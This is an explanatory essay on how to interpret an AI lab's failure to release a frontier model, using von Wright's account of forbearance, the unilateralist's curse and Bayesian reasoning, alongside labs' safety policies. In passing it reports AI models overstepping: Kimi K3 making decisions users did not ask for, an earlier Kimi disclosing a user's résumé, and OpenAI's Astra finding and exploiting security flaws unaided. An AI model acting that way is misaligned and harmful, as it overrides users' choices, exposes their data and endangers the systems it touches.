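# Could Not or Would Not: How to Read an AI Lab's Failure to Release a Frontier System

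## What can it mean when a lab does not release a frontier system?

Frontier systems are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached at a given time. A few companies, known as labs, build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with several Chinese labs such as Moonshot AI not far behind. A lab can release a frontier system by making it available to the general public or to any paying customer, or it can keep the system in house. Competitors, governments and people who worry about the dangers of AI follow these decisions, and they draw conclusions when an expected release does not come.

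Suppose the leading lab releases a new system in January, and by July its nearest rival has released nothing as capable. A government official has to explain why to a minister. The rival's main training run may have failed in March. The run may have gone well but produced a model too unreliable on long tasks for customers to accept. The rival may have a good model but too few chips to run it for millions of people. Or its staff may have been using an excellent model since February while its managers either argue about whether the public should have it or wait for the week when a launch would hurt the leader most. The official cannot tell which of these happened from the lack of a release alone.

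An absent release is the observation that a rival lab has not released a frontier system, whatever the reason. Some explanations are cases of inability, in which the rival lacks something that release requires, such as a finished model or the computing capacity to serve it. The others are cases of restraint, in which the rival could release the system but does not. The main difficulty is deciding what "could" means, and knowing what happens to a system before its release helps explain why.

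### The stages before a release

The lab first trains the model, using computers to adjust its numerical parameters, called weights, on very large amounts of data. Outsiders see almost none of this. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI treats this period as research and says it contains its models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments.

Then the lab tests what the model can do and how it misbehaves. Outside evaluators may take part at this stage. OpenAI has begun to let four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, evaluate its models and safeguards from the inside. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they work on site in a secure environment, under agreed rules on publication and disclosure. Testing can take months. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before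 it released GPT-4 in 2023, an example cited in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The silence in the official's puzzle lasted the same length of time.

The lab's staff start to use the system during or after testing. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define this internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect labs to use the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. The practice is already common. A 2026 revision of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before release. Testing is also hard to separate from use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that a lab can describe a system as research while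 using it for operational work, and so escape rules that apply only to deployment.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes one such system, a model trained for very long tasks. OpenAI had given some staff limited access to it, and in daily use the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused the access and used the failures to build new tests. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reports that the company then restored limited access. So a system can move backwards through the stages as well as forwards. By then OpenAI had credited the model with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry, and mathematicians could study the result even though they could not use the model.

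Some labs next offer limited access. The lab lets chosen partners use the system, and everyone else learns only what the lab and its partners choose to report. The system must be generally released before anyone with a credit card can try it and any testing firm can measure it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the firm Artificial Analysis had published a ranking for it by the next day.

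The deployment lag is the time between when a lab has a capability internally and when others can observe it. It can be weeks or many months, and an outsider who sees only releases doesn't know how long it is. The silent rival in the puzzle could be at any of the first four stages, or it could have no model in training.

### Four things a lab must be able to do

To release a frontier system, a lab has to be able to train it, make it reliable enough that people will want it, serve it to many users at once, and make it safe enough. A lab can have any of these abilities without the others.

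Training needs chips, data, money and people who have done it before, and it can still go wrong. Making the trained model reliable takes further work of a different kind. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that customers rarely buy a bare model. He lists what a working service adds: software that prompts the model, calls it repeatedly and handles its failures; tools such as web browsers and databases; search systems that feed it current information; machines to run it on; and contractual promises about uptime, security and support. A lab may have a model with high test scores and none of this ready. The model itself may also have faults. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 can be too eager when a request is ambiguous and make decisions the user did not ask for.

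K3 is also the best recent example of a lab that could build a frontier system but could not serve it to everyone who wanted it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At release it came third overall on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Moonshot could clearly train a model near the frontier. Within days of the launch, the company stopped taking new subscribers. Moonshot wrote that demand over 48 hours had come close to the limits of its capacity, and that it would serve existing subscribers first and admit new ones in batches as it added machines (quoted in ABC News, *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity*, 2026). K3 was also the slowest of six leading models that Taboga compared, at 32.9 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per second,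 less than half the speed of Fable 5.

Moonshot ran short of chips, but the reason is less clear. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the reporter that the company did not have enough for the surge in demand, and he thought the more likely root cause was that it had not foreseen how popular K3 would be. US-led restrictions, which keep the most advanced chips out of China, can also cause this kind of shortage.

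*Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July so that developers could download, adapt and run the model themselves. A lab that is short of machines can therefore leave the serving to others, if it is willing to give the model away. But few organisations have the chips and engineers to turn published weights into a working service, and Taboga judges that "Capability without capacity is not a complete product."

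Moonshot did release K3. But if it had forecast the demand correctly and waited until autumn to collect enough machines, outsiders would have seen no release in July, and some might have praised its patience.

A lab may be able to build a frontier system but not the safeguards it needs. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That put Astra over the "Critical" threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a model at this level requires stronger safeguards. Building them is a separate engineering project from building the model.

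Training and serving set hard limits. A lab cannot release a model it does not have, or serve customers without enough machines. Reliability and safety set softer limits, because someone has to decide how much is enough. Two labs with identical models and safeguards might reach opposite decisions only because one sets a higher standard. So when a lab says it could not make its system safe enough, that claim depends on both its engineering and the standard it chose.

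### Why an able lab may hold back

Even if the rival has everything it needs, it may still withhold its system, and fear of harm to the public is only one possible reason. In some cases that fear is justified. Astra, for example, can break into well-protected systems unaided, which makes it useful to criminals.

A lab may also withhold a system because it fears for its own reputation rather than for the public, though the two motives can look much the same from outside. An earlier version of Kimi once disclosed a user's résumé to an unrelated party. The disclosure was not a public catastrophe, but Taboga observes that banks, hospitals and government departments want documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable. A lab that sells to such customers may hold back a model because releasing it could lose the lab many contracts, even if the model would do little harm to the public.

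A lab may also hold back a system because serving customers takes chips that its researchers could use, and the largest models are the most expensive to run. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* quotes one researcher who expected labs to train a big model, keep it, and sell only cheaper models derived from it, partly because release invites copying. In distillation, a competitor asks a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese labs of doing this to its Claude models, through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. The accusation is contested, but a lab that merely finds it plausible has a reason not to release its best model.

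A lab can also hold back a finished system to time its release. A few days after K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the same index. Some commentators suspected that US labs keep trained models in reserve for such moments. Taboga finds the sequence consistent with that suspicion but adds that no public evidence confirms it. Another possible reason to hold a system back is competitive advantage. Stix and colleagues argue that a lab whose best system speeds up its own research can pull further and further ahead of its competitors, and may therefore choose to release less. The idea has some support among researchers: of the 20 who gave *AI Researchers' Views* a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

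Finally, the law may forbid release or undo it, as a US order did with Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026.

But labs are also under pressure to sell, and some of the same researchers described a culture of boasting about capabilities. A lab that could release a frontier system but says nothing is passing up money and praise. It probably has more than one motive for doing so, and its managers may not agree on which one mattered most.

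### What counts as restraint

Restraint, roughly, is not releasing a system that one is able to release. Georg Henrik von Wright, who lectured on norms and action at St Andrews between 1959 and 1960 (Gifford Archives, *Norm and Action*), gave an earlier and more precise version of this idea in his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. In its third chapter, he says that an agent forbears to do a thing on a given occasion if and only if he can do it and does not (Gifford Archives, *Act and Ability*). Forbearing therefore covers far fewer cases than not doing. Nobody forbears to change the weather, because nobody can change it, and a person in a room where the window is already shut does not forbear to shut it.

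This is the weakest sense of the word, and von Wright builds three stronger ones on it. In the first, the agent also knows that he can do the thing. In the second, he knows this and decides not to do it. In the third, he decides not to do it while feeling tempted, for which we have words like "abstain". The weakest sense is enough to distinguish inability from restraint, and it applies whatever the motive, so a lab that withholds its model to save chips shows restraint just as much as a lab that fears for the public. The stronger senses matter when somebody wants to infer a judgement from the lab's failure to release, because a lab that never considered release has made no judgement about it. The account can also be applied to companies, which von Wright counts as impersonal agents, though he leaves open whether their acts are ultimately acts of particular people.

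Von Wright separates two meanings of "can." A person has the ability to open a certain kind of lock if he normally succeeds when he tries. Someone without that ability may still open a lock once by fumbling, in which case he could open it on that occasion. Someone with the ability may also fail on a particular day. A lab that has built five frontier systems clearly has the general ability, but its sixth training run may still collapse, and the official's briefing concerns the sixth. Von Wright counts an unsuccessful attempt at something within one's ability as forbearance, though he admits that one could draw the line elsewhere. His classification fits labs poorly, because a lab whose run collapsed has held nothing back. It seems better to count that case as inability.

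Everyday talk about what a lab "can" do leaves out time and money. Let A(h, b) be the claim that if the lab set out today to release a frontier system and nobody intervened, it would succeed within time h at a cost of at most b. If A(h, b) is true and the lab releases no such system within h, it shows restraint relative to h and b. If A(h, b) is false, its failure to release one counts as inability.

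Suppose the rival needs two more months of training and $300 million of extra machines. Then A(6 months, $500 million) is true, but A(1 month, $500 million) is false because the training would not be finished, and A(6 months, $100 million) is false because the rival could not serve its customers. Whether the same rival counts as "able" on the same day therefore depends on the time and money allowed. Once A is true for some h and b, it stays true for any larger values, so a large enough allowance makes nearly every serious company "able", while a small enough one leaves only those with a finished product ready to release.

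The right horizon and budget depend on the question. For interpreting a lab's silence, it is natural to set the horizon to the length of the silence, counted from its start, and the budget to what the lab has or could readily raise. Six months without a release is evidence, at most, about what the lab could have done in six months.

### Hard cases

Suppose a lab could build a frontier system within a year if it tried. In von Wright's terms, it has the capacity to build one, meaning that it could acquire the ability, but it does not yet have the ability. Its failure to release a system over the six months of the puzzle is therefore inability, but if it never tries, its failure to release one over two years is restraint. These verdicts are consistent because they answer different questions, but two commentators with different time horizons in mind can argue for a long time about whether the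 lab "could" have released a system.

A harder case is a lab that withholds a working model because it cannot make it safe. This lab shows restraint, though it might be called unable to release because it lacks one of the four things that a proper release requires. Von Wright distinguishes acts by their results, so releasing the model with adequate safeguards and releasing it without them are different acts. The lab cannot do the first, so it cannot forbear from it. It can do the second and does not, so it shows restraint with regard to the unsafe release, the only release available to it. People usually have this case in mind when they praise a lab for caution. In the test A(h, b), "release" must therefore mean putting the system into customers' hands, whether or not the lab is satisfied with its safety. Otherwise the test would classify the most scrupulous labs as merely unable to release.

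Poor reliability can mean either that a lab could not release a frontier system or that it chose not to. A model that fails often enough is not a frontier system when customers use it, whatever it scored in the laboratory, and a lab that has only such a model cannot release what the leader released. If the model's faults are tolerable, keeping it back is a choice, though nobody can say exactly where faults become tolerable.

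On von Wright's account, hindering someone from an act is the same as forcing him to forbear it, and nobody can hinder people from doing what they could not do anyway, so a government ban that really stops a release presupposes a lab that was able to make one. This is why A(h, b) includes the condition that nobody steps in. The forbidden lab shows restraint, but the government imposed it, and the lack of a release reflects the government's opinion of the system, which may be quite different from the lab's. Von Wright distinguishes preventing an act from "disabling" someone, as when an injury takes away a man's ability to do something. Denying a lab the chips it needs to train or serve a model is closer to disabling, and leads to inability. If being permitted means only that no prohibition exists, then, as von Wright remarks in a later passage in the Gifford Archives, there are any number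 of things that one is permitted to do and cannot do, so a lab whose government has raised no objection may still have nothing to release.

Some labs might say that they would not release a frontier system even if they had one. Until they have one, this is a prediction about their own conduct, not restraint or forbearance, because they have nothing to withhold. The prediction may be sincere, but it is easy to make, and nobody can check it until the lab has such a system. A written rule adopted in advance is a bit better, since outsiders can compare it with what the lab does later, as they could when Astra crossed OpenAI's threshold.

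In the last case, an actor may be incapable of taking a step only because it earlier judged the project a bad idea and stopped developing the means. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) raises this possibility while discussing why, when many well-meaning actors can each take a risky step alone, somebody takes it too often. One of the paper's remedies is a majority vote among those capable of taking the step. If the vote leaves out actors who stopped developing the means because they thought the project was a bad idea, it is biased towards those who liked the project enough to prepare for it.

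A lab that never began to train a frontier model is unable to release one today, but its inability goes back to a decision. Von Wright gives the example of a man on the bank of a river too wide for him to swim. He cannot forbear to cross it, because he cannot cross it. But he can try, so he can forbear to try by staying on the bank. An observer would see the same behaviour from a strong swimmer who had decided not to cross. The lab likewise forbore to try, at a time when it could have had a frontier model within two or three years.

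A lab may also have dropped its largest project for reasons other than danger, for instance because investors lost patience or because it saw more profit in small models for phones. A few years later, it will be just as unable to release a frontier system as a lab that stopped out of fear. To classify the silent rival correctly, the official would have to know what its managers decided a year or two before the leader's launch and what reasons they gave each other.

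## Why does it matter whether a silent lab could have released?

A lab with a finished system of its own has to decide whether to release it, while the official in the puzzle only has to explain the rival's silence. Suppose the lab's managers think, without being sure, that release would do somewhat more good than harm, and they notice that three other labs have released nothing comparable. If those labs could have released a similar system and chose not to, the managers have a reason to doubt their own judgment. If the labs had nothing to release, the managers can learn nothing from their silence about whether release is wise.

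### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is that the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

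The idea comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the object most. In the model, N actors each want to take a step only if its true value, V, is positive. None of them knows V. Each forms an estimate, which equals V plus a random error that is independent of everyone else's. If V is negative, an actor makes a mistake when its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. Call the probability of this p. One actor avoids the mistake with probability 1 − p, and all N avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is

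P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor then wrongly takes the step only if its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 29% with two actors, 40% with three, and about 50% with four, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

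The curse is milder for reversible steps. A lab that serves a model from its own machines can switch it off, but Moonshot cannot take back the weights of Kimi K3.

If the actors cannot confer, each can still correct for the curse by setting a higher bar. An actor's choice makes a difference only when all the others decline, because otherwise the step happens anyway. So it should judge its estimate on the assumption that it is the most optimistic of the group. Bostrom and colleagues work out the best bar for a simple case, in which the true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the errors in the estimates have the same spread, and every actor knows this and uses the same rule. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. Two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1.

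### Counting the wrong rivals

N is the number of actors able to take the step. A lab with no frontier system cannot release one by mistake, so it adds nothing to the danger the formula measures. Its failure to release also does not reflect any estimate of the value of releasing.

Suppose the managers' own estimate is 0.8 and all three silent rivals have systems ready. Then N is 4, the bar for release is 1, and the lab should hold back. But if two of the rivals never finished training, N is 2, the bar is 0.54, and the lab should release. Under the same assumptions, an estimate of 0.8 implies an expected value of 0.40 if no rival could release, because an estimate this noisy deserves only half weight. The expected value falls to about 0.10 if one able rival has declined, and to about −0.07 if three have. The managers know the same things about their own system in each case, so the change in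 sign comes only from the number of rivals able to release.

A lab that thinks three rivals are able when only one is will therefore turn down some steps worth taking. If both able labs make this mistake and use a bar of 1, they will take a step whose true value is +1 only 75% of the time, compared with 90% under the right bar. They will also take fewer harmful steps, with the chance of taking one whose true value is −1 falling from 12% to 5%. But averaged over all the steps they might face, they lose nearly three quarters of what they could have gained by correcting for the curse.

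The lab can also count the same silence twice. Its managers might raise their bar to 1 because three rivals are able to release, and then lower their estimate because all three are silent. But the higher bar already assumes that the other labs have declined.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had to guess what silent rivals could do. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, which meant that an enormous explosion might be possible. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere could announce the same thing. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

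### The cautious lab's argument

A lab that holds back because its rivals have released nothing is relying on an argument with several steps, which its managers may never write down:

1. Our rivals have not released a system like this one.
2. They could have.
3. So they judged it too risky.
4. Their judgement is worth something.
5. So release is probably riskier than we thought, and we should hold back.

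If the rivals could not have released, their silence gives the managers no reason to think that the rivals judged the release at all, so it doesn't support the conclusion that releasing is a bad idea. The release may still be a bad idea, but the managers have to rely on their own estimate. If only some of the rivals could have released, only those rivals' silence counts as evidence.

Even when a rival could have released a system, its failure to do so may not mean that it judged release too risky, since a lab may hold back a finished model to save chips or to time a launch. The formula also assumes that the labs' errors are independent, so three labs that all relied on the same outside test give the managers something closer to one opinion than three. Finally, it assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it, so the rivals must have been judging roughly the same step.

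The argument still has some force if a lab could not release a system only because it once thought such systems too dangerous to build. Even then, its managers were judging a project rather than the system now under discussion.

Sometimes a lab states the missing premises itself. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company was delaying its latest model. The company had found that its misuse classifiers, filters that catch dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It gave its researchers six more weeks to improve the safeguards, limited employees' use of the model, and left open a longer delay if the work was not satisfactory by January.

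A rival can learn from this announcement that Anthropic had a model and why it kept it back, but still has to ask how far the judgement applies to its own case. Amodei was comparing Anthropic's safeguards with Anthropic's own standard. A rival with a similar model and weaker filters should take the announcement as a warning, while one with much better filters faces a different decision. Amodei also wanted to influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a strategy of "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" so that other companies feel pressure to match them. That does not make the stated reason false, and the delay was costly, but a rival should read the announcement partly as an attempt to influence it.

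### Two ways to be wrong

Managers who mistake another lab's inability to release for a warning withhold a system that people could have used, for instance to find and repair security flaws. Their company loses revenue and perhaps its lead. They may also wrongly believe that their rivals have tacitly agreed to hold back. If the three silent labs only lack chips, they will release as soon as the chips arrive, and the cautious lab's delay will have achieved nothing.

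Deferring to one's peers also raises a more general worry. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do no good. If Ellsberg had deferred to them, the papers would have stayed secret. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this counts against their advice, though they suspect that people remember the mavericks who turned out well more easily than those who turned out badly.

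When a lab holds back a system because it is dangerous, managers elsewhere who mistake its silence for inability will assume that the lab is merely behind and miss the warning. In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that the model might have reached the company's critical level of hacking ability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI announced the pause, but if it had said nothing, a competitor with a similar model might have attributed the delay to slow engineering and sold its own model with ordinary safeguards. The public would have suffered most of the harm from the resulting break-ins, and no later correction could have undone them. Managers who want to launch are also drawn to this mistake because they would rather believe that they are ahead than that they have missed something.

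Comparing the possible losses gives a rough idea of how sure a lab needs to be before it holds back a release. Let q be the probability that the silence is a warning the lab ought to heed, L the loss from ignoring such a warning, and D the loss from a needless delay. Holding back is the better choice when qL is greater than (1 − q)D. If ignoring a true warning does 20 times as much harm as a needless six-week delay, the lab should wait whenever q is above about 5%. If D grows in proportion to time, a 48-week delay does eight times as much harm as a six-week one, and q must be above about 29%. So a weak suspicion can justify a short pause for more testing without justifying a long one.

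### Rivals in the labs' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both account for competitors in their safety policies, so a mistake about what a rival can do may change what they require of themselves.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The company could always revise that commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the policy had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not keep similar ones. The February 2026 rewrite made this dependence on other developers explicit. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

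Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Two of its three clauses concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automated research. The threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further.

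Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust these requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

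| Clause | What has to be true of rivals | What the lab then does | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delays development and deployment as needed while its significant lead lasts | What rivals are developing, released or not |
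| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their risk reduction, and delays as needed until it can | Rivals' capability and safeguards, released or not |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | Rivals' safeguards |
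| OpenAI's adjustment, as announced | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements, under the conditions above | Release |

No Anthropic clause in the table depends on a release. A rival with a highly capable model would stop Anthropic from being in the lead even if only the rival's own staff used the model. An outsider who knows only that the rival has released nothing cannot tell whether it has such a model, and so cannot tell whether the clause applies. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information either and will have to use its best judgement.

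The lead clause may soon matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 10 November, in which the company states that it has met the automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, to have crossed the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not. The filing does not identify the future models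 or give a date, but if one is imminent, whether Anthropic must meet the stricter standard depends on what it knows about its rivals.

A lab that reasons from the curse becomes more careful if it believes that its silent rivals could release, but under the lead clause, believing that they have such a model, or will soon, frees Anthropic from a promise to delay. Mistaking a rival's inability for restraint therefore makes a lab too cautious under the first kind of reasoning, but can remove a reason for caution under the second. Doubt about rivals can also remove that reason, because the clause requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. The policy still leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances, and the reason Amodei gave for the delay in November was the state of the company's own safeguards.

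If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the ground that other developers' systems pose risks anyway, its risk report must set out what it knows about competitors' present and future capabilities. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Competitors, in turn, have difficulty judging Anthropic's capabilities. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster.

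Outsiders can check OpenAI's trigger much more easily, because a release is public. As long as no rival releases a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the clause gives OpenAI no ground for relaxing its requirements, whether rivals are unable or unwilling to release. The reason does affect how long this lasts, because a lab that lacks chips may get them next month without anyone changing their mind about the danger. The clause itself may not last either. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. On 1 September OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify Astra.

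## How much does an absent release say about a lab's view of the risk?

The managers with a finished system and the puzzled official both have to decide how much a rival's failure to release a system should change their minds. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, if they are willing to roughly estimate how likely the rival was to release.

A system is dangerous if releasing it would do more harm than good, and safe otherwise. Let a be the probability that the rival is able to release this kind of system. Let r_S be the probability that a lab able to release the system does so if it is safe, and r_D the probability that it does so if the system is dangerous. A lab that tests its systems and acts on the results has a lower r_D than r_S.

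A release takes both ability and a decision to go ahead, so the rival releases a safe system with probability a·r_S and stays silent with probability 1 − a·r_S. If the system is dangerous, the rival stays silent with probability 1 − a·r_D. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the silence is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe:

(1 − a·r_D) / (1 − a·r_S)

To get the new odds of danger, the official multiplies the old odds by this ratio.

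Suppose r_S is 0.8, r_D is 0.3, and the official initially thinks danger and safety are equally likely. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the later examples unless they come from a named work, because nobody has measured such probabilities for a real lab. If the rival was certainly able to release, the ratio is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and the probability of danger rises from 50% to 78%. If the rival had an even chance of being able to release, the ratio is 0.85/0.6, or 1.42, and the probability rises only to 59%. If the chance was one in ten, the ratio is 1.05 and the probability rises only to 51%.

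The official should also lower the estimate of the rival's ability. A lab with nothing to release is always silent, while an able lab is silent 20% of the time if the system is safe and 70% of the time if it is dangerous, or 45% on average. Silence is therefore evidence of inability, and with a at 0.5, it lowers the chance that the rival was able from 50% to about 31%. The probability of danger moves so little because it is a weighted average of 78%, the right figure if the rival was able, and 50%, the right figure if it was not, and the 50% figure now gets more than two thirds of the weight.

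The minister may care less about the danger than about whether the rival believes in it. To estimate the chance that it does, the official needs an assumption about why able labs hold systems back. Suppose an able lab keeps back 20% of its systems for commercial reasons, whether or not they are dangerous. It also judges 62.5% of dangerous systems too risky to release, and never misjudges a safe one. It then releases 80% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones, as in the example. The last column of the table gives the chance that a silent lab had judged its own system too risky.

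| Chance that the lab is able, before the silence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger, after | Chance that the lab was able, after | Chance that it judged its system too risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 78% | 100% | 69% |
| 50% | 1.42 | 59% | 31% | 22% |
| 10% | 1.05 | 51% | 5% | 3% |

So if the official thinks the rival had an even chance of being able to release a system, "they must think it's too dangerous" is probably the wrong explanation of its silence, even though the silence is some evidence of danger. The official's initial estimate of the danger also matters. An estimate of 10% would rise to 28%, 14% or just over 10%, depending on how likely it was that the rival could release a system.

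Better judgement by the rival would help less than one might expect. If a perfect lab released every safe system it could and never a dangerous one, r_S would be 1, r_D would be 0, and the ratio would be 1/(1 − a). If a is 0.5, the absence of a release only doubles the odds of danger, raising an even chance to 67%. If a is 0.1, the ratio is 1.11, and the absence of a release is almost worthless as evidence.

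### Commercial reasons

The example assumes that an able lab holds back one system in five for commercial reasons, and the true share may be much higher. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the most common argument for keeping research-capable models internal was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 of the 25 transcripts. The limited supply of computing power came up in ten. One researcher suggested that spending $100,000 on computing power to run such a model in house might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries.

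If commercial reasons stop a release with probability c, regardless of the danger, r_S and r_D are both multiplied by 1 − c. Suppose c rises from 20% to 60%. An able lab then releases 40% of safe systems and 15% of dangerous ones, and the likelihood ratio for a lab that is certainly able falls from 3.5 to 1.42. A lab with c still at 20% but only an even chance of being able has the same ratio. An absent release is therefore equally weak evidence of danger whether the lab often withholds good models for commercial reasons or often has no model to release.

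Pressure to sell works in the other direction. It came up in 10 transcripts, and one interviewee, a startup founder, said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. If this pressure raised r_S to 0.95 and left r_D at 0.3, silence from a lab that was certainly able to release would multiply the odds of danger by 14. But if the lab had only an even chance of being able, silence would still multiply them by just 1.62.

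The capabilities that make a model dangerous may also give a lab commercial reasons to withhold it. A model that can do AI research is worth more to its owner than an ordinary one, and it is also more worrying in other hands. If labs mostly keep such models to themselves, as half of the interviewees with a clear opinion expected, the lack of a release could be good evidence that a lab has a dangerous model but poor evidence that the lab considers it dangerous.

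### Three silent rivals

The managers in the previous section had three silent rivals. Suppose each rival has an even chance of being able to release, and the managers start from even odds of danger. If the rivals' abilities are independent and each decides for itself, each silence is separate evidence, and the three likelihood ratios of 1.42 multiply to about 2.84. The probability of danger rises from 50% to 74%.

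Now suppose that the three are either all able or all unable. Half the time none of them can release, and silence is certain. The other half of the time all of them can, and all three stay silent with probability 0.343 (0.7 cubed) if the system is dangerous and 0.008 (0.2 cubed) if it is safe. The ratio is then

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.343) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.008) = 1.33

and the probability of danger is 57%. Three silent rivals of this kind are weaker evidence of danger than a single silent rival, whose ratio was 1.42. This looks wrong at first, since an extra refusal ought to add something. But the managers do not see refusals. They see three silences, which would be a remarkable coincidence if all three labs had a safe system ready and a fairly unlikely one even if the systems were dangerous. The easiest explanation is that none of them had anything to release, and the chance that they were able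 drops from 50% to 15%. With five such rivals the ratio falls to 1.17, and with ten it is 1.03. Ten independent rivals, by contrast, would multiply the odds by about 33.

If the managers found out that all three had been able to act, the ratio would jump to 43. The strength of the evidence from a group's silence therefore depends almost entirely on whether its members could have acted.

Real labs are probably closer to the second case. They depend on many of the same chips and on similar methods, so the same shortage or unsolved problem can stop several at once. US-led chip restrictions, for example, affect every Chinese lab. In 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers named computing power as a possible limit on progress towards automated AI research, and in 5 they named data. Labs can also gain the ability to build a system at about the same time, because ideas spread between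 them. In three transcripts, researchers doubted that a lab could keep a lead for long, because staff change employers, spies steal secrets and different teams make the same discovery.

The dependence is incomplete, since Moonshot ran out of capacity for Kimi K3 while its American competitors kept serving their own models. Managers who thought the two cases equally likely would get a ratio of 1.79, which is still closer to 1.33 than to 2.84.

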